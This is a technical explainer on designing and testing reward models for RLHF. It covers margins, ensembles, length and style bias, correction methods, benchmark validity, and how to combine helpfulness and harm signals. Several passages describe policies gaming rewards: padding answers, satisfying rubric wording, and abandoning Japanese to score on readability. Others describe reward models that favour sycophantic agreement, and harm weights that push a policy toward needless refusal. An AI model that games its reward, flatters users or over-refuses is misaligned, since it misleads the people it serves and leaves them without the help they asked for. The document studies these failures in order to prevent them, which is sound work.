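Some raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, and a margin adds that information to the loss. Llama 2 replaces the score difference $\Delta$ with $\Delta - m$, where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, answers rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. If the reward model scores these answers 1.2 and 0.4, the margin raises the gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.90, so training keeps pushing the scores apart well after the gradient would otherwise have become small.

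Adding a margin to the loss that grows with the strength of the rater's preference should help a reward model distinguish a serious fault from a trivial one. It also makes the model learn any inconsistency in how raters use labels like "much better", and it stretches the reward scores, so the KL penalty coefficient beta needs retuning. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at scale. If score gaps widen on strongly preferred pairs while held-out accuracy stays the same, the margin is only changing the scale of the scores.

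Centring sets a zero point for the scores, which preference comparisons leave undetermined. One method adds a small penalty on $(r_w + r_l)^2$, the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. The penalty can move scores of 11.2 and 10.4 to 0.4 and −0.4 without changing the predicted preference, because the difference stays the same. This keeps scores in a convenient range and stops them drifting during training. A heavy penalty distorts the scores when answers appear in several pairs. If three answers deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0, no single shift centres every pair, so the penalty shrinks the gaps between them.

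Centring places zero midway between the scores of a prompt's two training answers, whether both were excellent or both were poor, so it does not make scores comparable across prompts either.

### Ensembles and distributions

A team can train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores to catch answers that one model overrates by accident. Suppose three models give a sound answer 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6, and a garbled one 4.0, 1.0 and 0.4. The garbled answer wins 1.8 to 1.5 if the team averages the scores, but loses 0.4 to 1.4 if it uses the lowest score. A padded answer that gets 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 beats the sound one under either rule, because all three models overrate padding.

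In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism, that ensembles cannot single out and remove a particular bias. Starting the members from different model families might make their mistakes less alike, given what Christian and colleagues found. Every member has to score every rollout, so the compute required grows with the size of the ensemble. Close agreement among the members on answers that people dislike is a warning sign.

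Raters can also disagree in ways that more training data would not resolve. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model to predict a distribution of ratings for each answer instead of one score. The model estimates several quantiles for qualities such as helpfulness, then weights these qualities according to the prompt. Averaging $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted ratings $r$ can then penalise divisive answers. With $\lambda$ at 1, an answer equally likely to earn 0 or 4 has a mean rating of 2 but counts the same as one certain to earn 0.68. In Dorka's experiment, a policy trained with this penalty gave fewer extremely bad answers.

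This 8B model scored 91.2 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. But a model that predicted a single rating for each quality had already reached 90.8, so nearly all of the advantage seems to come from training on ratings rather than from predicting their spread. Harder tests have since replaced the original benchmark.

### Scalar heads, judges and rubrics

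A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after an explanation. Its instructions can change without retraining, it can work through a calculation before deciding, and a person can read its reasons. A scalar head takes much less compute to run on millions of rollouts and gives finely graded scores. When Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate answers from 1 to 10, several answers to the same prompt often received the same rating. If every rollout gets a 7, a method that uses the prompt's average as its baseline gives them all an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

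Lambert reports that generative judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model tests. Malik and colleagues found an exception in maths, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 and the best scalar model overall scored 77.6. Both are well behind today's models, so a team should repeat the comparison with the judge it plans to use.

A written rubric divides the judgment of an answer into separate criteria, such as whether an answer to a medical question mentions when to see a doctor. This makes it easy to trace a bad score to specific criteria, and ten yes-or-no criteria give eleven possible totals. However, the policy can learn to satisfy the wording of each criterion while the answer as a whole gets worse, for instance by listing every required point without explaining any of them. A sign of this problem is that rubric scores rise while overall preference for the answers falls.

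For tasks with checkable answers, a scalar head can instead learn from labels of "correct" and "incorrect". Lambert calls the resulting model an outcome reward model if it predicts at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model if it judges each step of the reasoning. These labels apply to single answers, so a score of zero naturally corresponds to even odds of being correct. Most qualities that people want in a chatbot lack such labels.

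### How length and style enter the score

Suppose that raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and that the reward model can at first detect only length. The loss is then lowest when the model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, which is the natural log of the 60:40 odds. Further training should shift credit to whatever made the longer answers better, but length is easier to detect than correctness, so some of the bonus for length can remain. If all of it remained and beta were 0.2, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a longer answer over an equally good shorter one by 7.6.

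Length bias can arise even when the training data shows no explicit preference for longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for a standard reward model trained on such data. Because longer answers may also be better, Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed. On maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

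All five reward models tested failed to identify correct answers reliably. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Opening the correct answer with an admission of uncertainty reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

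Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built from one model family ranked that family's answers higher than other reward models did, even when the training data were the same. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical an answer was of one language model than of others. This measure's correlation with reward was only about 0.1 on average, but for some models it was 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. A team can test for this effect by checking whether the reward model consistently scores one model's answers above others that people judged equally good.

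### Corrections and their side effects

Fein and colleagues remove length from the reward model's internal state. They average the states for padded answers and for concise answers, and take the difference as the direction $p$ that represents length. Before the scalar head reads a state $h$, they subtract the part that lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

This needs few examples and no retraining. The table compares its effects with those of two other corrections that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

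| Correction | Effect on length | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the length direction, older reward model | Correlation with reward 0.61 to 0.07 | RewardBench 2 accuracy 70.1 to 69.3 (mean of five models) |
| The same, choosing the best of 64 maths answers | Mean correlation within a prompt 0.076 to 0.007 | Correct answers 62.1% to 62.8% |
| Subtract a curve fitted to score and length | Mean correlation across prompts 0.32 to 0.04 | Maths accuracy 3.6 points lower in one case |
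| Penalise each token during policy training | Answers 204 to 170 tokens | Trivia accuracy 56% to 41% |

Lamparth and colleagues first measured the fitted curve's effect across all prompts together, where it nearly eliminated the correlation with length. Within single prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before. A correlation across prompts can come from the prompts themselves, and only differences within a prompt affect the best policy.

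The token penalty is the only correction in the table that the researchers tested by training a policy, a 3B Llama model, with four runs at each penalty strength. Answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and that confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty shifted the training pressure from length to confidence, since hedges use tokens and reward models score them lower. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a team that tested only that would have missed the damage.

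Correcting a reward model's length bias too much or too little can make the policy's answers drift in length. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the learned reward favoured short answers before correction. Across four runs with increasingly strong correction, the policy's answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. These runs trained on maths, so the numbers may not carry over to rewards learned from preferences.

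This kind of repair has so far not worked for agreement with the user. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, and Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any corrected reward model on at least two different starting policies, using best-of-n selection or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

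## Testing a reward model before training against it

The only conclusive test of a reward model is a full training run, which takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate. Smaller tests can rule out some candidates first. The test that needs the least compute is accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of preference pairs kept out of training where the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. In a best-of-N test, the reward model picks one of N sampled answers, and people or an automatic check judge its picks. A small trial run briefly trains the policy itself.

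Accuracy and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N, because a perfectly accurate one always picks the best of the N answers. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it can move the policy much further. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as probable, because the answer must first appear among the 16 samples, while PPO has no such limit. If the reward model badly overrates an answer that the policy produces once in a million tries, best-of-16 will almost never reveal the mistake, but PPO may eventually sample that answer and make it much more probable.

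In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three of the reward models did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but two of them soon made the policy worse when used in PPO training.

### What accuracy predicts

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine reward models by the chatbots they produced. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer picked at random from its ranking became the rejected one. DPO on each reward model's pairs produced a chatbot, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine chatbots without knowing which was which.

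Of the many measures tried, accuracy on a separate set of human votes best predicted how the chatbots would fare, with a correlation of 0.77. Counting only a reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with how the chatbots fared. Four of the nine chatbots did no better than the model they started from, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

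With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to overstate its correlation. Because DPO trains on fixed pairs, the policy also has little opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against both best-of-N and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For the best-of-N test, the Tülu 3 8B SFT model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The researchers used a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right, so the choice of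 answer mattered less. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for a team whose policy is already strong.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same SFT model against each of 17 reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Training it with DPO instead, on the same preference data as most of the reward models, had raised the average to 60.3.

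| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A low benchmark score is a rough warning that a reward model will produce a poor policy. The three reward models with deliberately reversed labels scored badly and produced poor policies, as expected. Above a score of about 50, the benchmark is almost no help in predicting PPO results for the nine matched models. Across those nine, the PPO result has a correlation of −0.26 with benchmark score and −0.11 with best-of-16, and with only nine runs, neither can be distinguished from zero. The best policy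 came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, also found PPO results hard to predict. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with those results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests.

The levelling-off in Malik and colleagues' results should be read with some caution, because they report the best intermediate checkpoint of each run. A run that peaked early and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good to the end, so the nine reward models may differ in how long a team can safely train against them.

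### The warning about lineage and prompts

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. One scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and was the best of the 17 at choosing among the policy's own answers, yet PPO against it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu model descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so their lineages differ only in later training.

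The prompts do not explain this result, because one of the three reward models was trained on exactly the same preference data as several of the matched ones, and its policy scored 56.4, about 3 to 4 points below theirs. Mismatched prompts also lowered scores independently. When PPO used Tülu's prompts, reward models with the right lineage that had been trained only on Skywork's data produced policies that scored 1 to 3.7 points below the matched group.

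The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. The Llama-based reward models ranked the policy's starting answers well, so poor ranking of those answers cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps their scores for those answers were too close together, or PPO led the policy to answers that they scored too highly. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with beta reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained, which is some evidence against the idea that the reward signal was too weak. They don't report runs with a larger beta, which would have tested whether it was too strong.

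They advise copying a leading reward model's recipe rather than its weights. This means training on the same preference data, but starting from one's own SFT model and including prompts like those planned for PPO. The experiments covered only one policy, so the harm from ignoring this advice could be quite different with other policies.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be a poor guide for training. Their argument rests on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

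$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score. Let $V$ be the average of this over the training prompts at the start of training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise true reward by a chosen amount is at least

$$C \cdot V^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the ranking is.

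The proof has two steps. When all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. The higher derivatives are also tiny, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

Take four answers, A to D, in ascending order of true quality, and suppose the policy gives each a 25% chance.

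| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Reward model 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 of 6 | 0.0125 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 3.25 |

D's advantage is 0.15 under the first reward model and 2.5 under the second. For a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, average true quality at first rises 14 times as fast under the second model, even though that model ranks B above C. In best-of-N selection, the first model would never do worse than the second.

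Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes that answer improves quickly, but if it almost never does, nearly every sample gets the same score and training is slow. Razin and colleagues use this case to prove that different starting policies can need different reward models, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

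### The experiments on variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The share of on-policy pairs in the training data ranged from 100% to zero, and the remaining pairs were UltraFeedback answers from other models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, all converted to a common scale.

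| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations partly reflect the artificial sixth model, and the researchers do not suggest that accuracy is harmful. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

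Early in training, training against one of the learned reward models worked better than training against the true reward. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, so their advantage was mainly speed.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The most helpful reward model differed from policy to policy. One had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. High variance alone therefore isn't a reason to choose a reward model.

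Held-out accuracy should be measured on the current policy's answers. Ranking the five reward models by accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs would have put the one with no on-policy training first, even though it was the least accurate on the answers it would score during PPO.

### How far rescaling helps

In the four-answer example, multiplying the first reward model's scores by 16.1 raises their variance to 3.25. True quality then rises slightly faster under the first model than under the second, because the first ranks all four answers correctly. For a fixed KL penalty, this rescaling is the same as dividing beta by 16.1.

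Real scores contain errors, and rescaling enlarges those too. If every score in the example also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, error accounts for 44% of the first reward model's total variance but only 0.3% of the second's, and rescaling changes neither share. Razin and colleagues scaled the rewards up in preliminary experiments and saw the same pattern as before. They suggest that rescaling might help more if the policy sampled more answers per prompt, which would make the gradient estimate less noisy.

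Some training methods rescale each prompt separately, dividing its advantages by the standard deviation of its scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping this division improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The division gives a prompt whose scores differ mostly by error as much influence as one with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the normalised update grows as a prompt's reward variance shrinks. However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division can speed up convergence by adapting the step size to each prompt. These findings are compatible if small score differences are trustworthy in some settings and not in others. A team using a learned reward model should check whether its small score differences are trustworthy before relying on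 rescaling.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge model that explains its verdicts can be tested in another way. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward was +1 if the judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but policy quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

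The judges' explanations differed much more than their verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a user froze during a presentation, and the better answer is the more sympathetic one. A judge picks that answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether a judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed the check, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's. They also counted how often a judge got both the verdict and the reason right. Across the judges they used for training, this stricter score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict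 accuracy alone.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts. Checking reasons still predicts better, but with only six judges, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Rewarding a judge for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts also improved the policy trained against it. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with a 14B judge trained only on verdicts, and to 61.7 when the judge was also rewarded for sound reasons. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

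The check relies on a single reference explanation, which may miss other good reasons to prefer an answer. Gemini's decisions matched human ones well (an F1 score of 0.90), but on only 53 examples. A scalar reward model outputs no explanation to check, so a team has to rely on indirect tests, such as Fein and colleagues' comparisons with padded answers.

### Previews and trial runs

A short trial run shows what outputs the policy learns to produce when it is trained against the reward model. The run should use the actual policy, since a reward model that suits a smaller policy may not suit a larger one. Reward rose in both of Lai and colleagues' runs, which shows why a team also needs an independent measure, such as human comparisons or a different judge. A short run can still miss over-optimisation that appears later.

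Teams that already have several trained policies may be able to preview a training run with a new reward. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that if the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the best policy's log ratios to the reference are the same weighted sum of the old policies' log ratios. The method scores a small set of answers with the new reward, fits the weights by regression, and uses them to combine the existing policies' token probabilities during generation, without further training. A coverage score measures how much of the new reward's variation the old policies explain on held-out answers, and a low score means the preview is unreliable.

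Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters. The preview can only recombine behaviour that existing policies have learned, so it could easily miss a new way of exploiting the reward model. It may reduce the number of trial runs needed, but a final one is still necessary.

### A test procedure in order of cost

1. Compare the reward model's lineage and training prompts with the policy's. This takes no computation. If either differs, retrain the reward model from the policy's own SFT model before doing anything else.

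2. Run a public benchmark, which takes about 8 minutes for an 8B model on RewardBench 2. Reject very low scorers and look closely at the weakest domain, but don't use small differences to rank the rest.

3. Sample 16 answers from the current policy to each of a few hundred training prompts and score them. Put the candidate reward models on a common scale, then compare the spread of scores within each prompt. Read some of the near ties, because a narrow spread is correct when the answers really are equally good.

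4. Have people label pairs of these answers and measure accuracy on them. With 500 pairs and accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 4 points. If the reward model is a judge that writes explanations, check a sample of its reasons too.

5. Use the same samples for best-of-N selection at N = 2, 4, 8 and 16, and ask people to compare the picks with randomly chosen answers. If quality falls as N rises, the reward model is already choosing answers that it overrates, and PPO will probably make this worse.

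6. Train the actual policy briefly against the two or three best candidates, with beta tuned separately for each. Save checkpoints throughout and compare them at equal KL divergence, using a measure that played no part in training. Keep the results from the end of each run as well as from its best checkpoint, since a candidate that peaks early and then declines is a risky choice for a longer run.

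## Combining several reward signals

Most chatbots are trained on more than one reward signal. A team may have one model that scores helpfulness, another that scores harm, a rule about length and a prediction of what users will like. A policy-gradient algorithm needs one advantage for each answer or token, so the team has to merge these signals. How it merges them determines which quality the chatbot sacrifices when two conflict.

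### What a weight controls

The usual way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. The policy learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores across those answers, not on its weight alone.

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt, while a style score has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 4. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.2 for style. If the two scores are uncorrelated, style accounts for about 75% of the variance in the combined reward, despite having less than half the weight of helpfulness. To make the weighted standard deviations match the 7 to 3 ratio of the original weights, the team would have to cut the weight on the raw style score to 0.075.

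*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the methods that divide each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores. When the signals are uncorrelated, the correlation between one signal and the final advantage equals the standard deviation of that weighted signal divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example, that is 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.86 for style.

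The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for accuracy, and the other measured readability. Training on the plain sum of the two raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing Japanese at all. A judge model preferred its output to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time.

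### Normalising each signal separately

The obvious repair is to give every signal the same spread before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_k)},$$

where $j$ is one answer and the mean and standard deviation cover all the sampled answers to that prompt. With this change, the translation model improved slightly on both scores, and the judge preferred it 68.8% of the time.

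*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding signals does not make the updates larger. It also identifies a second fault in the plain sum. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.71 and the other +0.71, whether the other passes one check or both. Normalising each reward separately gives ±0.71 if the other answer passes one check and ±1.41 if it passes both.

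Three later papers proposed new methods and also compared GDPO with a weighted sum: *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) and *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Study | Task and model size | Weighted sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
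| Liu and colleagues | Tool calls, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | AIME maths, 1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Maths, 8B | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Tool use, 8B | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calls, 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Maths, 4B | 39.0 | 13.4 |

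GDPO did best in the paper that introduced it and roughly tied in most of the others. The last row shows a collapse, since the model scored 25.8 before training. It learned to stay within the length limit 97.8% of the time but lost half its accuracy. An 8B model did the same. However, Jiang and colleagues also tried separate normalisation without GDPO's rescaling across the batch, which scored 38.8 on the same task, almost level with the weighted sum. The collapse may therefore come from the rescaling or from a bad setting. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without the rescaling.

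Jiang's and Hu's methods scored higher than GDPO on average in all of these comparisons. Both change only the number that divides the weighted sum of rewards, so a signal with a large spread still dominates within a prompt. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to balancing the signals may instead come from better-sized updates.

Separate normalisation can also add noise through each signal, because *RAGEN-2* describes how dividing by a very small spread produces noise. On a recipe question, for example, a safety model's random errors can count as much as real differences in helpfulness. A team with learned scores can reduce the problem by dividing each signal by its standard deviation estimated over many prompts, instead of recalculating it for every prompt.

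Rare signals have the reverse problem. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised GDPO, a signal's total influence is proportional to the share of prompts on which it varies. With equal weights, a safety score that separates the answers to only 5% of prompts has a twentieth of the influence, measured by squared advantage, of a score that separates the answers to all of them. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that rescaling by variance can also distort objectives whose reward scales deliberately encode their priority.

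*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports four failed attempts to apply a similar method to a search agent with five reward signals. Verma attributes the failures to correlation between the signals. A thorough search tends to improve the answer but also costs more, so the separate advantages partly cancelled and diluted the signal for correctness. One of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weak evidence about the method itself.

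All these comparisons except the translation experiment used rewards from automatic checks. None of them tested GDPO on a typical mixture of learned helpfulness and safety scores.

### Thresholds and conditions

Even a well-scaled weighted sum lets a large amount of one quality compensate for a lack of another. Three answers to a dangerous request can serve as an example, with a harm score that is positive for unsafe answers.

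| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness − 0.1 × harm | Helpfulness − harm | Penalty of 2 if harm is above 0 | Helpfulness counts only if harm is 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe, partial help | 2 | −0.5 | 2.05 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The full instructions get the highest reward when the weight on harm is small, and the refusal gets it when the weight is 1, because the policy keeps earning reward for becoming safer than it needs to be. A threshold removes that incentive by treating every answer below it as equally safe. But it also treats slightly and very unsafe answers alike, and a small error in a score near the threshold can change the reward by 2.

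The last column makes one reward conditional on another, which people often call gating. With gating, no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. But the full instructions and the refusal both get 0, so the reward doesn't favor refusing over giving the instructions. Yuan and colleagues object to gating more generally because it discards useful distinctions among answers that fail the condition.

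*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. The reward also credits indirect help, such as a safe alternative, so the model can earn reward for safe responses other than a bare refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse unsafe requests, though the two models differ in many other ways.

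Conditions help most when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Any model can quickly shorten its answers, but getting more of them right is hard. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made them exceed it noticeably more often.

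The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the starting model's 85.6%. The change also made the effect of adjusting the weight more predictable. These experiments used automatic checks. If a learned score controls the condition instead, an answer that exploits its errors receives both rewards, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to exploit that score.

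Yuan and colleagues propose a softer rule that works on advantages. When the main advantage $A_1$ and the secondary advantage $A_2$ have the same sign, the rule adds them. When they conflict, it uses approximately

$$A_1\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_2|}{|A_1|}\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the secondary signal's weight. The bracket stays above zero, so the secondary signal can shrink the main advantage but never reverse it. Take a wrong answer that is pleasingly short, with a main advantage of −0.5 and a secondary one of +1.2. With $\alpha$ at 1, a sum gives +0.7 and makes the wrong answer more probable. The new rule gives −0.008. A final recentring can still change that sign, but it can't lift an answer that the main signal disfavours above one that it favours.

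On six maths benchmarks, this raised accuracy to 59.9%, against 51.0% for the weighted sum, and kept more answers within the length limit. Yuan and colleagues also applied it to answers about images, with safety as the main goal and helpfulness as the secondary one, and report that safety improved while helpfulness stayed strong. This second use is closer to ordinary preference training, but the main evidence again comes from automatic checks.

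### Limits with adjustable penalties

Choosing a weight for harm means guessing in advance how much helpfulness a given reduction in harm is worth. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on harm instead, and training finds the weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early example.

Their raters judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The comparisons of helpfulness trained a reward model, $r$. The other judgements trained a cost model, $c$, which learned to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The safety labels thus supply the zero point that comparisons alone leave undetermined. Training then aims to

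$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice the policy maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. While average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness regains influence.

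Dai and colleagues applied this constraint in three rounds of fine-tuning Alpaca-7B. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. The researchers also added new adversarial prompts from the second round on, so the gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable multiplier. Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

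However, the limit applies to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. The cost model also misclassified about one answer in seven in the later rounds. Teams using this method should therefore track the worst answers as well as the average, and have people label a sample.

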